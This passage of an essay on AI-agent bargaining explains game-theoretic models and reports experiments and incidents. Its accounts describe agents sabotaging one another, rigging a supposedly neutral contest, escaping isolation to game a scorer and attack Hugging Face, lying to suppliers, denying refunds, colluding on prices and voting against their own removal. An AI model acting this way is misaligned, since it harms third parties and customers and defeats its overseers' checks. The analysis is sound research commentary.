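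Software can make some promises easier to keep. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes commitment devices, which restrict what an agent can do or penalise it for breaking its word. On the company's server, the operating system could cap each agent at half the memory, which would remove the option to defect. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that people can't, and might use them when bargaining with one another.

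Other features of software make commitment harder. A new version or extra hardware can make an agent much stronger overnight, the kind of rapid shift Powell warns about. A principal can also replace an agent or change its instructions after a deal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that even when the principal means to deal fairly, the agent's own interpretation while running determines whether the agent does so.

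Being able to commit firmly doesn't always help. Miller and colleagues give the example of two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that changes its utility function so that it would rather get nothing than accept less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents make this change, both get nothing. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists such incompatible commitments, along with different ideas of fairness, among the reasons intelligent agents might still fail to cooperate. It treats good bargaining as a skill that does not automatically come with intelligence.

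### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some prizes don't seem to allow a compromise. Two programs might try to register the same web address, or one might need at least 80 per cent of the memory to finish anything. Fearon accepts that this could lead rational sides to fight, but he doubts that it often does, because the sides can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for instance, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars between families.

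Powell argues that indivisible prizes are another commitment problem. A fight over such a prize is a lottery that destroys some value, so both sides would do better with an ordinary lottery at the same odds. If A's chance of winning, p, is 0.6 and fighting destroys 0.1 of value for each side, the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 for a fight. The same reasoning covers an agent that prefers gambling to an equal split. But the loser of the lottery may reject the result and fight anyway.

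Of the three causes of failure, indivisibility should be the least serious for software agents. A computer can divide memory into very small units and switch its processor between jobs many times a second. Agents can also draw lots with a random number that both can check, and an operating system can then give the winner access and lock out the loser. Agents that don't share a trusted system could agree to simulate a fight and abide by the result, but this is harder because each would have a reason to exaggerate the strength it entered into the simulation.

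### Repeated play

Agents that expect to meet again may not need outside enforcement. Suppose the testing and sales agents play the prisoner's dilemma every night with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator). Each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects every night after that.

Let δ be how much the next night counts compared with this one. It is below 1 if the agent is impatient or if there may not be a next night. Cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting tonight is worth 5 now and 1 on every later night, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

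3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2

If δ is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9. If δ is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.67, so the threat of permanent defection isn't strong enough to sustain cooperation.

Neither agent has to care about the other for them to cooperate, but each must be able to see what the other did, and they must not both know in advance which night is the last. If they did, neither would have anything to lose by defecting that night, so neither would have a reason to cooperate the night before. Even if both give future nights a lot of weight, they could get stuck defecting every night, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

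Repetition does not help Fearon's gunslingers, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. An agent that could permanently delete its rival would be in the same position. An agent can also cooperate for a long time to win trust and then defect when the stakes are highest, a strategy that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls "last-mile betrayal". A software agent that exists for only one task may have no next round, and one that can return under a new name can escape its reputation. A principal that is accountable for the agent's record still has a reason to make it behave.

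Law could help keep such relationships going. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that AIs should be able to make contracts and hold property, as corporations can, to reduce the risk of catastrophic conflict. Mohseni replies that these rights support trade only while an AI gains more by continuing to trade than by breaking the agreement. The gains from trade shrink as the AI comes to need people less, so someone would eventually have to enforce the law against it. If the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on that AI's goals instead.

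### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Some writers expect even a powerful AI whose goals differ from people's to settle into a fairly peaceful relationship with them. They point to three patterns in nature:

- **Mutualism**, in which both sides benefit. People could try to wipe out bees but gain from pollination. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys.
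- **Avoidance**, in which keeping away is easier than fighting. Divers usually swim away from jellyfish and don't try to exterminate them.
- **Indifference**, in which one side pays no attention to the other, as people mostly ignore plankton.

These writers argue that greater ability makes peaceful options easier as well as violent ones, so by itself it gives no reason to expect more violence. An AI that needed energy might invent a better way to collect it and leave existing power stations alone. It could also trade with people because it could communicate with them, as ants, for example, cannot.

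The number of peaceful relationships in nature reveals little about what happens when a stronger species wants what a weaker one has, because most species never compete with people for anything important. People destroyed rainforest habitats mostly without hostility to the animals living there. Those who argue from nature's peaceful relationships accept that indifference can be destructive in this way, but they still think catastrophe is unlikely.

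Greater ability may make every option easier without making an agent more likely to avoid conflict, because the agent chooses by comparing its options. Suppose eliminating a rival would use 10 units of energy and avoiding it would use 3. An agent that wants to save energy avoids the rival. If better technology reduces elimination to 1 unit and avoidance to 2, both become easier, but the agent now saves energy by eliminating the rival.

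Mohseni objects that many partnerships between unequal species last only while the stronger one needs the weaker. The population of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, a part of the cell that began as a separate organism, after acquiring another way to do an essential job. In other partnerships that last, including domestication, the stronger side controls the weaker one's reproduction. Supporters of the peaceful view reply that domestication might leave people better off, as it arguably has for some cats. Even if it did, people would still live on terms that the AI set.

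Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing to an AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. Such an AI might have a modest goal or find what it needs elsewhere. The danger comes from an AI that keeps finding uses for land, energy and materials, which it could obtain by outbidding people without attacking them. The analogies therefore support the claim that very unequal agents can live in peace, but they can't be used to estimate how likely this is for an AI with open-ended goals.

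### Changing goals to become a better partner

An agent that can rewrite its own program has another way to win trust. Miller and colleagues argue that it might change its final goals if this made others treat it better. An agent normally has a reason to keep its goals, because a future version with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. But in some situations, changing its goals is the best way to achieve the original ones.

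The prisoner's dilemma shows how this could work. Suppose the testing agent rewrites its utility function to subtract 3 points whenever it defects against a partner that cooperates. Defecting then gives it 2 instead of 5, so it does better to cooperate if the sales agent does. It still does better to defect if the sales agent defects, so the change doesn't make it easy to exploit. If both agents make the change and can check each other's new function, mutual cooperation becomes stable and gives each agent 3 points by its original goals, compared with 1 if both defect.

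In an example from Miller and colleagues, one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only thumbtacks. Both change their utility functions to value the two products equally, because they expect a reliable alliance to produce more of each. Miller and colleagues list three conditions for such a change:

- The agent expects the change to serve its old goals better.
- The agent cares how others will treat it.
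- Others can at least partly observe its utility function.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because an agent would do even better if it could convince others that its goals had changed without changing them, or if it hid a program that would later restore its old goals. Others would know this and look for proof. If goals are easy to rewrite, a partner also has less reason to trust that the new ones will last. Current language models don't contain a readable utility function that a partner could inspect, so this form of trust remains hypothetical for them.

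Changing its goals does not necessarily make an agent kinder, either. The agent that refuses less than $80 changed its goals to get a better deal, and another might add a desire for revenge to deter attacks. Miller and colleagues also consider a world in which many agents with the same technology compete for scarce resources, cannot agree to limit their rivalry, and die if they fall slightly behind. Each would gain by giving more weight to goals that influence the others in its favour, until little of its original goal was left.

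An agent far stronger than everyone around it has little to gain from being trusted, so Miller and colleagues expect it to keep the goals it already has.

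## What current AI agents do when their tasks collide

Bargaining models usually assume that each side knows the other is an agent with its own goals. Software agents often have to infer this from indirect signs, such as a changed file or a stopped program. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what several versions of Claude, the company's language model, did in that situation.

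### Three agents and one backend

The idea for the test came from behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each copy to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of a web service that runs on a server) in a different programming language. The backend sat on a fourth machine that all three could change, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

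All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The set-up makes this an easy mistake. Suppose one agent installs its Rust version and later finds a TypeScript version running instead. It can tell that somebody has undone its work, but not why. When it puts the Rust version back, it undoes the TypeScript agent's work, which gives that agent the same reason to suspect deliberate obstruction, though both may only be repairing their own work.

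The agents then began to sabotage one another, which was aggressive as well as competitive. They locked each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and disguised their own programs as harmless ones or as another agent's.

Agents also had very little to lose by fighting. They had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out, so whoever acted first could win almost at once. Fearon's gunslingers have a similar incentive to shoot first. The backend was hard to divide too, because each agent's instruction required all of it to be in one language. An agent that cared only about its own migration would have had a good reason to lock the others out in every episode.

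Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- Force, in which one agent locks the others out.
- Passivity, in which all but one of the agents refuse to go on.
- Truce, in which all three agree to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
- No settlement within the four hours.

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement, and dozens ran out of time. Episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes. In many of the successful truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They left apologies in files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

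Nobody had given these agents interests of their own, and an agent gained nothing from its language winning except having carried out its instruction. Conflicting assignments were therefore enough to start a fight, without any wish for power or survival. But every model had the same task, opportunities for sabotage and time limit, so the differences in how the fights ended must come largely from the models themselves.

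Anthropic suspects that it matters whether an agent can consider what the other agents are trying to do and recognise when to stop and defer to a person. It attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a recurring failure to consider others' goals. But the models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which part of their training made the difference.

More capable models were not always more peaceful. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the other agents out first, and in some episodes they later reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counted these episodes as truces, so the 98 per cent figure describes how the conflicts ended, not how peacefully the agents behaved beforehand. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the other two and called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an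 endless struggle that would leave the service unusable. A more skilful agent can also use force sooner, before it knows what the others want.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the best-performing backend. This resembles the lottery that Powell suggests for an indivisible prize, except that everyone knows a lottery's odds. The Rust agent proposed its contest expecting to win. In its reasoning, it described the plan as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the codebase, which ended the conflict but meant abandoning their users' instructions. Agents that asked a human to intervene instead left the choice of language to people.

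The truces are counterexamples to the claim that agents with conflicting tasks must fight. The experiment is more informative about the weaker claim that they fight unless someone prevents it. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 fit this claim fairly well, but Mythos 5 fits it only early in some episodes. Since the tendency to fight varies this much between models of one family, it looks more like a result of training than of having goals.

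The episodes can't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. Anthropic created the conflict deliberately, hid the agents from one another and gave them no set procedure for reporting a clash. A company running three migrations of one service would presumably have someone the agents could ask. The three agents in each episode were also copies of the same model, so the results don't show what a Mythos 5 agent would do against a rival less willing to stand down.

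### Crowding without hostility

Agents can also ruin a shared resource without treating one another as enemies. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to submit jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had been more restrained, so these figures don't show how much work was lost.

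It is hard for one agent alone to ask less often. Suppose a system can read 100 requests a second and picks at random when more arrive. If ten agents each send ten requests a second, each gets a tenth of the system's capacity. If one of them sends 30 instead, it accounts for 30 of the 120 requests and gets a quarter of the capacity. If all ten send 30, each is back to a tenth, and two-thirds of the requests go unread. This has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, and an agent can end up in it by wanting only to finish its job.

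The agents' similarity makes the problem worse. When 30 copies of a model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the players could talk, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time. Copies that always act alike would do better if they all cooperated than if they all defected, but acting alike doesn't ensure that they cooperate. Similarity can also make agents too cooperative with one another, as when Anthropic's pricing agents colluded against customers.

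Agents' tasks can collide even when the agents share a goal. Anthropic told swarms of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together over 12 hours, and every swarm produced a bad game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 submitted 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 submitted 980, but few went into the final version because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because they avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and had most of its changes accepted.

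Anthropic suggests that agents might avoid failures like the flooded queue if they had a central forum where they could agree on rules for a shared system. It expects that whether this works will depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the underlying model is to collaborate.

### Fisheries and other commons

Researchers were studying such conflicts before language models became agents. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of simple agents from scratch with rewards in small video games. A sequential social dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma spread over many moves, so cooperation is a pattern of behavior rather than a single choice. In one game, two agents collected apples, and each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other. Firing brought no reward, but the agents learned to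 do it more often when apples were scarce. In another game, two wolves earned more if both were close to the prey when one of them caught it, and they learned to hunt together. Greater ability, in the form of larger neural networks, made the agents more aggressive over apples but more cooperative in the hunt.

Those agents had never read anything, so human writing can't explain their aggression. Language models are very different, because their training gives them many human ideas about fairness and fishing. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) uses a simulation called GovSim to test how language models handle a shared resource. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and can discuss it. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100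 tons. If it falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. Otherwise, the simulation ends after 12 months.

A full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent, but taking slightly more is enough to destroy it. If each agent takes 12 tons, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. After another month at the same rate, 20 tons remain and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents take everything. Each ends up with 32 tons, when it could have had 120 over the year. An entirely selfish agent therefore has a reason to hold back if it thinks ahead and expects the others to hold back too.

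Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and on two mathematically equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7 per cent and GPT-4-turbo at 40 per cent. Most of the other models never lasted the full 12 months, and the smallest usually exhausted the resource in the first month.

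These failures seem to come more from poor foresight than from selfishness. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model on its own for a sustainable catch, none gave one more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this question also kept the resource alive for longer, and their scores accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time. General ability could explain this pattern, but an intervention also points to foresight. Researchers added a sentence to the agents' memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average, although the sentence included no appeal to care about one another.

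Conversation also helped. Among the more successful models, agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22 per cent compared with those that could. Piatti and colleagues also added a newcomer to four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle on a norm, and told it to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. Survival fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to fish less. The newcomer's selfishness came from its instructions, and one such agent was enough to harm the whole group.

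Later work mostly supports these results, with some qualifications. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery test with three runs per model. Large models could sustain the lake with or without the added sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. The researchers also mixed a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, and found that strong models could lead weaker ones to behave similarly. This suggests that a poor performer's behaviour depends partly on the models around it.

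Better reasoning does not guarantee cooperation, though. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when coordinating had no downside for them. It recommends describing the environment in which agents cooperated instead of treating cooperation as a stable property of a model. GovSim's environment is unusually equal. As *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out, every agent has the same role and the same right to fish, so the results don't apply directly to groups in which one agent can take whatever the others leave.

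### When there is not enough for everyone

In the original fishery, all five agents can do well if they show restraint. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, changed this by making every agent need seven units of fish a round. An agent that falls short must use its savings, and it leaves the game permanently when they run out. Rehm ran eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and compared a full lake with two that shrink. In some runs, the agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and were bound by the results.

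| Lake | Sustainable catch once the lake has shrunk (five agents need 35) | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinking further | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

A group counted as surviving if it completed all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if its members voted someone out. The improvement on the full lake is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. The effect of scarcity is much clearer, since groups on the shrinking lakes nearly always failed, with or without laws.

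A catch of 28 units is exactly enough for four agents, so a group on the smallest lake could survive by removing one member early. The agents often proposed this. Across all the lakes, 16.9 per cent of proposed laws had a preview that named an agent for removal, but only 1.6 per cent of those laws passed. Rehm then took a conservation law that one group had passed before its removal clause applied to anyone, and varied when the removal would happen and what the voters saw. The law passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen only in some later crisis. Showing voters the full code didn't close the gap, even though most of them then described the removal in their own words.

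These agents did favour themselves. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for their own proposal when the preview named them for removal than when it named another agent. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposal 85 per cent of the time when a peer would be removed and 3 per cent when it would be removed itself. Unlike the migration experiment, the game gave each agent something resembling a life to lose. The preference was also easy to change. In a test with a fixed law, a single sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. This makes their self-preservation hard to describe as a fixed drive, but it isn't reassuring, because a principal could add a sentence with the opposite effect.

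Extra resources reduced the conflict as well. When Rehm gave groups on the smallest lake a common treasury of 100 units, proposals to remove anyone almost disappeared, and survival rose to 27.5 per cent. The treasury could cover a shortfall of seven units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. Most groups still failed, because they overfished or didn't share the treasury in time.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

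The simulations involve only a few agents and a problem that researchers designed. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that a real society of agents would need individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and a large population with lasting interactions. They find that existing systems have only some of these. Two or three agents negotiating over a price, for instance, are too few for communities to form or for opinions to spread between groups.

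An incident in July 2026 involved many more agents. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of them on separate cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the incident and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

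Many of the agents wanted a general way to fool the program that scored their tasks. Some experiments could give the group useful information but would probably ruin the task of the agent that ran them or end its run. Some agents recruited volunteers for these experiments by looking for others that had little time left and urging them to take part. Wijk and colleagues saw a number of cases in which volunteers crashed, broke or ended their own runs while passing on information. One agent agreed to a risky test and announced that it would report back, but its record stops immediately afterwards.

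Other agents were more reluctant. One first reasoned that it should obey the group, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own task was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds". It decided to go ahead, but Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it did. An agent with a great deal of its budget left hesitated for the same reason before others persuaded it. The investigators could not establish how that experiment ended. Another agent, which had thought of one of these experiments, withdrew before submitting its work because it decided that the risk to its own task was too great.

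Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the answer to their task illegitimately and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. Suppose an agent values each other agent's success at α times its own. An experiment that raises the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each produces three more successes on average. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of success does better by volunteering if α is above about 0.003, but an agent with a 60 per cent chance needs an α above 0.2. A sacrifice by an agent that expects to fail is therefore evidence of only slight concern for others. The scorer did not actually check whether agents had seen the answer, so some volunteers may have given up a real chance of success.

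The agents' everyday behaviour is better evidence of concern for others. They freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no attempts to profit from others' work without contributing. Some agents described their actions as altruistic in their reasoning. However, helping peers was not the main reason for the attack. When an AI analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the attack's peak, it found that 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 mentioned helping peers, empowering the group or returning favours. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications closely.

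The agents also handled some collisions better than the three migrating copies did. They developed conventions for who owned a shared file, for asking others to wait, and for inviting them to veto a plan. In one case an agent found that an absent teammate's file had vanished. It announced a countdown so that others could object, and replaced the file only when nobody did. The owner later thanked it. These conventions didn't always work. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan, and some agents overwrote each other's work.

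One likely reason for the difference is how the tasks were related. On the message board, one agent could pass its task without making another fail, so the agents had a common interest in finding a trick that worked for everybody. In the migration experiment, only one language could win. The migrating agents also began without knowing that others were there, while those on the board could ask. Both groups included copies of the same model, so being copies did not guarantee either peace or conflict.

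Unselfish behaviour within the group did not protect anyone outside it. Agents often recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was beyond what their task allowed, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. The cooperation was a form of collusion, since it harmed a third party and was meant to get around the rules of the test.

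In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall of Anthropic says he was struck by the agents' "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. The investigators had six days at OpenAI to study more than a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

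*AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (i24NEWS, November 2026) reported three hypotheses about the behaviour from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Training to be helpful and agreeable might make agents give in to pressure, they might have absorbed examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice from human writing, or their training might have rewarded groups of agents for a shared result. The first would explain why one agent asked for a delay and then gave way, but it fits less well with the agents that tried risky experiments soon after someone suggested the idea, before the recruiters began. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, but OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If the agents that used them earned higher rewards, training could have taught them to help one another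 without anyone intending it.

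## Whether commercial AI is built to compete

Anthropic's three migrating agents fought although their instructions included nothing about winning. A business that puts an agent in charge of buying or pricing has a more direct reason to want it to compete, because money the agent saves in a negotiation comes from the other side. But the business also wants to keep its customers, get reliable deliveries from its suppliers and avoid lawsuits. Which of these aims the agent is given depends on both the developer that trains the model and the business that deploys it.

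### From a company's interest to an agent's behaviour

A business usually leaves most of its wishes out of the instructions it writes for an agent. A human manager told to make as much money as possible would assume the owner did not mean fraud, and would also fear prosecution. An agent has to get such limits from its training or its instructions. If a vending machine owes 200 customers $3 each, an agent that cares only about the bank balance is $600 better off ignoring their emails.

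The developer influences the model earlier, through the rewards used in training. Suppose a developer trains a model on simulated businesses and scores each attempt by the final bank balance. Training reinforces whatever the model did before a high score, so if it got a lower price by inventing a rival offer, it becomes more likely to do so again, even though nobody asked it to lie. The developer can subtract a penalty for lying, but only when its checks catch the lie. If a lie gains $50 and the checks catch one in ten, a $200 penalty still leaves lying worth $30 on average, and only a penalty above $500 makes it a loss. The model may also learn to tell the kinds of lies that the checks miss.

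The business then chooses among the finished models. If it compares only their profits, it may pick one that earns more through tactics the business would have forbidden had it known about them. Developers that want to sell to the business have a reason to raise those profits, so this mild form of market selection can favour dishonest agents even if nobody involved wants one.

### Why a market might favour hard bargainers

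In a single sale, every dollar off the price moves from the seller to the buyer. If a supplier would accept as little as $1.50 for a bottle and a shop would pay as much as $2.50, their agents are bargaining over a dollar, and the one that gives in first gets less of it. The shop sees the price straight away, but it may never learn that the supplier offered the next good deal to somebody else because the shop's agent had been unpleasant.

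Rivalry can give an owner a reason to build an agent more aggressive than the owner is. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), by the economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, shows this for the pay of human managers, and the reasoning carries over to the rewards of software. Suppose two firms make the same product for $1 a unit, and the market price in dollars is 13 minus their combined output in units. If each firm's agent maximises profit, each firm makes 4 units, the price is $5 and each firm earns $16.

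Now suppose one owner adds a $3 bonus to its agent's score for every unit the agent sells. That agent makes 6 units, and the other does best to cut back to 3. The price falls to $4, so the first firm earns $18 and the second $9. If both owners add the bonus, each agent makes 5 units, the price is $3 and each firm earns only $10. The table gives the first firm's profit and then the second's.

| | Second owner adds no bonus | Second owner adds the bonus |
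|---|---|---|
| **First owner adds no bonus** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **First owner adds the bonus** | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

Each owner earns more with the bonus whatever the other does, so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. Their agents end up pursuing sales at the expense of profit, though neither owner wanted this for its own sake. Customers benefit because the price falls from $5 to $3.

The bonus works only if the rival knows about it and adjusts, and it also depends on the kind of market. When firms with slightly different products compete by setting prices, Fershtman and Judd found that an owner gains from an agent known to keep its price high, because the rival can then charge more too. A profit-seeking owner may therefore want either an aggressive agent or an accommodating one, and the accommodating one may be worse for customers.

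### Why honesty can pay better

Most businesses deal with the same people more than once. Ignoring a $3 refund request saves $3 but could lose a customer who buys a drink every week, which at a margin of 65 cents is worth about $34 a year. A supplier that catches an agent inventing a rival offer may stop believing the agent's real ones. The risk of such losses deters an agent only if the other side finds out, remembers and can go elsewhere, so it protects a regular customer much better than a tourist.

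The law can also require a business to honour or pay for its agent's false statements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Such rulings give businesses a reason to buy agents that don't misinform customers.

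Competition law imposes harsher penalties. Under the US Sherman Act, agreeing on prices with a competitor is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. A court can imprison people who use a pricing agent to fix prices, and an agent that negotiates a cartel by email leaves a written record. But like a developer's checks, the law deters a company less when the company expects nobody to look. A price-fixing charge under the Act also requires an agreement, and rivals who simply watch each other's prices may never make one.

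These arguments support opposite conclusions, and theory doesn't settle which is stronger. That depends on how often the parties deal with each other, how easily they can detect cheating and what the owner measures.

### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has AI agents run simulated businesses and studies what they do. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) described the first version, in which an agent ordered stock, set prices and paid daily fees for a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop from which it rarely recovered. The agents were too unreliable for the runs to show much about business ethics.

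Newer models can keep a simulated business running long enough for their methods to matter. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to end with as much money as possible. It finds suppliers by email, haggles with them and answers customers' complaints. The leaderboard ranks agents only by their average bank balance over several runs, so the scoring doesn't penalize lies or unpaid refunds.

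In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported that the models can email one another, trade goods and send money. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a machine that charges slightly more than its neighbours can lose most of its sales.

The agents' instructions may also differ between the two versions. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the Arena agents' mission as making more money than the other models. An agent whose only goal is to be ahead gains nothing from a deal that earns every machine the same amount, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Some of the rivalry in the Arena may therefore come directly from the instruction.

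### The training that Anthropic removed

Claude Opus 4.7 was very good at this business, but it lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds. Anthropic had trained it in business skills and in robustness against agents that try to cheat or exploit it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic therefore left the training out for Opus 4.8.

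Both deception and profit fell with Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found no instance of it using the deceptive or power-seeking tactics of earlier Claude models, such as lying about refunds or using control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. The final balances below are from the single-agent test, at two settings of how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Fall |
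|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 | 73% |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | 27% |

The fall at maximum effort probably overstates the effect of the missing training. Opus 4.8 used about five times as much reasoning text at maximum effort as at high effort. Andon Labs suspects that this filled the model's working memory more often, so its records were replaced with summaries and information was lost. The 27 per cent fall at high effort is probably a better estimate, although the two models also differ in other ways.

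Honesty explains only part of even that smaller loss. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high. It also often left its machine mostly empty and, in the Arena, refused to lower the price of a Coke even when sales stopped. An agent doesn't have to lie to turn down a scam or restock a machine. Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers, which may have helped it get some of its low prices, but nobody has measured how much the lies were worth.

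The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is the closest thing to a test of whether design makes a commercial agent ruthless, and it suggests that it does. The goal and the simulated market stayed the same, and the model behaved better after its developer changed the training. But Opus 4.8 also had many other improvements, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that change. Anthropic's own finding about the effect of the training supports the link, but the company published only its conclusion, without figures for how much of the dishonesty the training caused.

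The improvement was also incomplete. Anthropic wrote that Andon Labs had found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour discussed in earlier system cards, but Andon Labs reported on the same day that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. In one case the model considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules did not forbid collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. When the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to collude, it had written about ethics and integrity. Opus 4.8 reasoned mostly about possible punishment, and an agent that behaves well for that reason can be expected to behave worse where nobody is checking.

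Anthropic had a commercial reason to accept lower vending profits. It sells the same model to programmers, lawyers and banks, who would suffer if the model were generally dishonest and may never need it to run a vending business. The company also reported that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flaws in code unreported. But it said it was also working on training to improve the model's business ability while keeping its behaviour ethical.

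### Cheating and winning are different things

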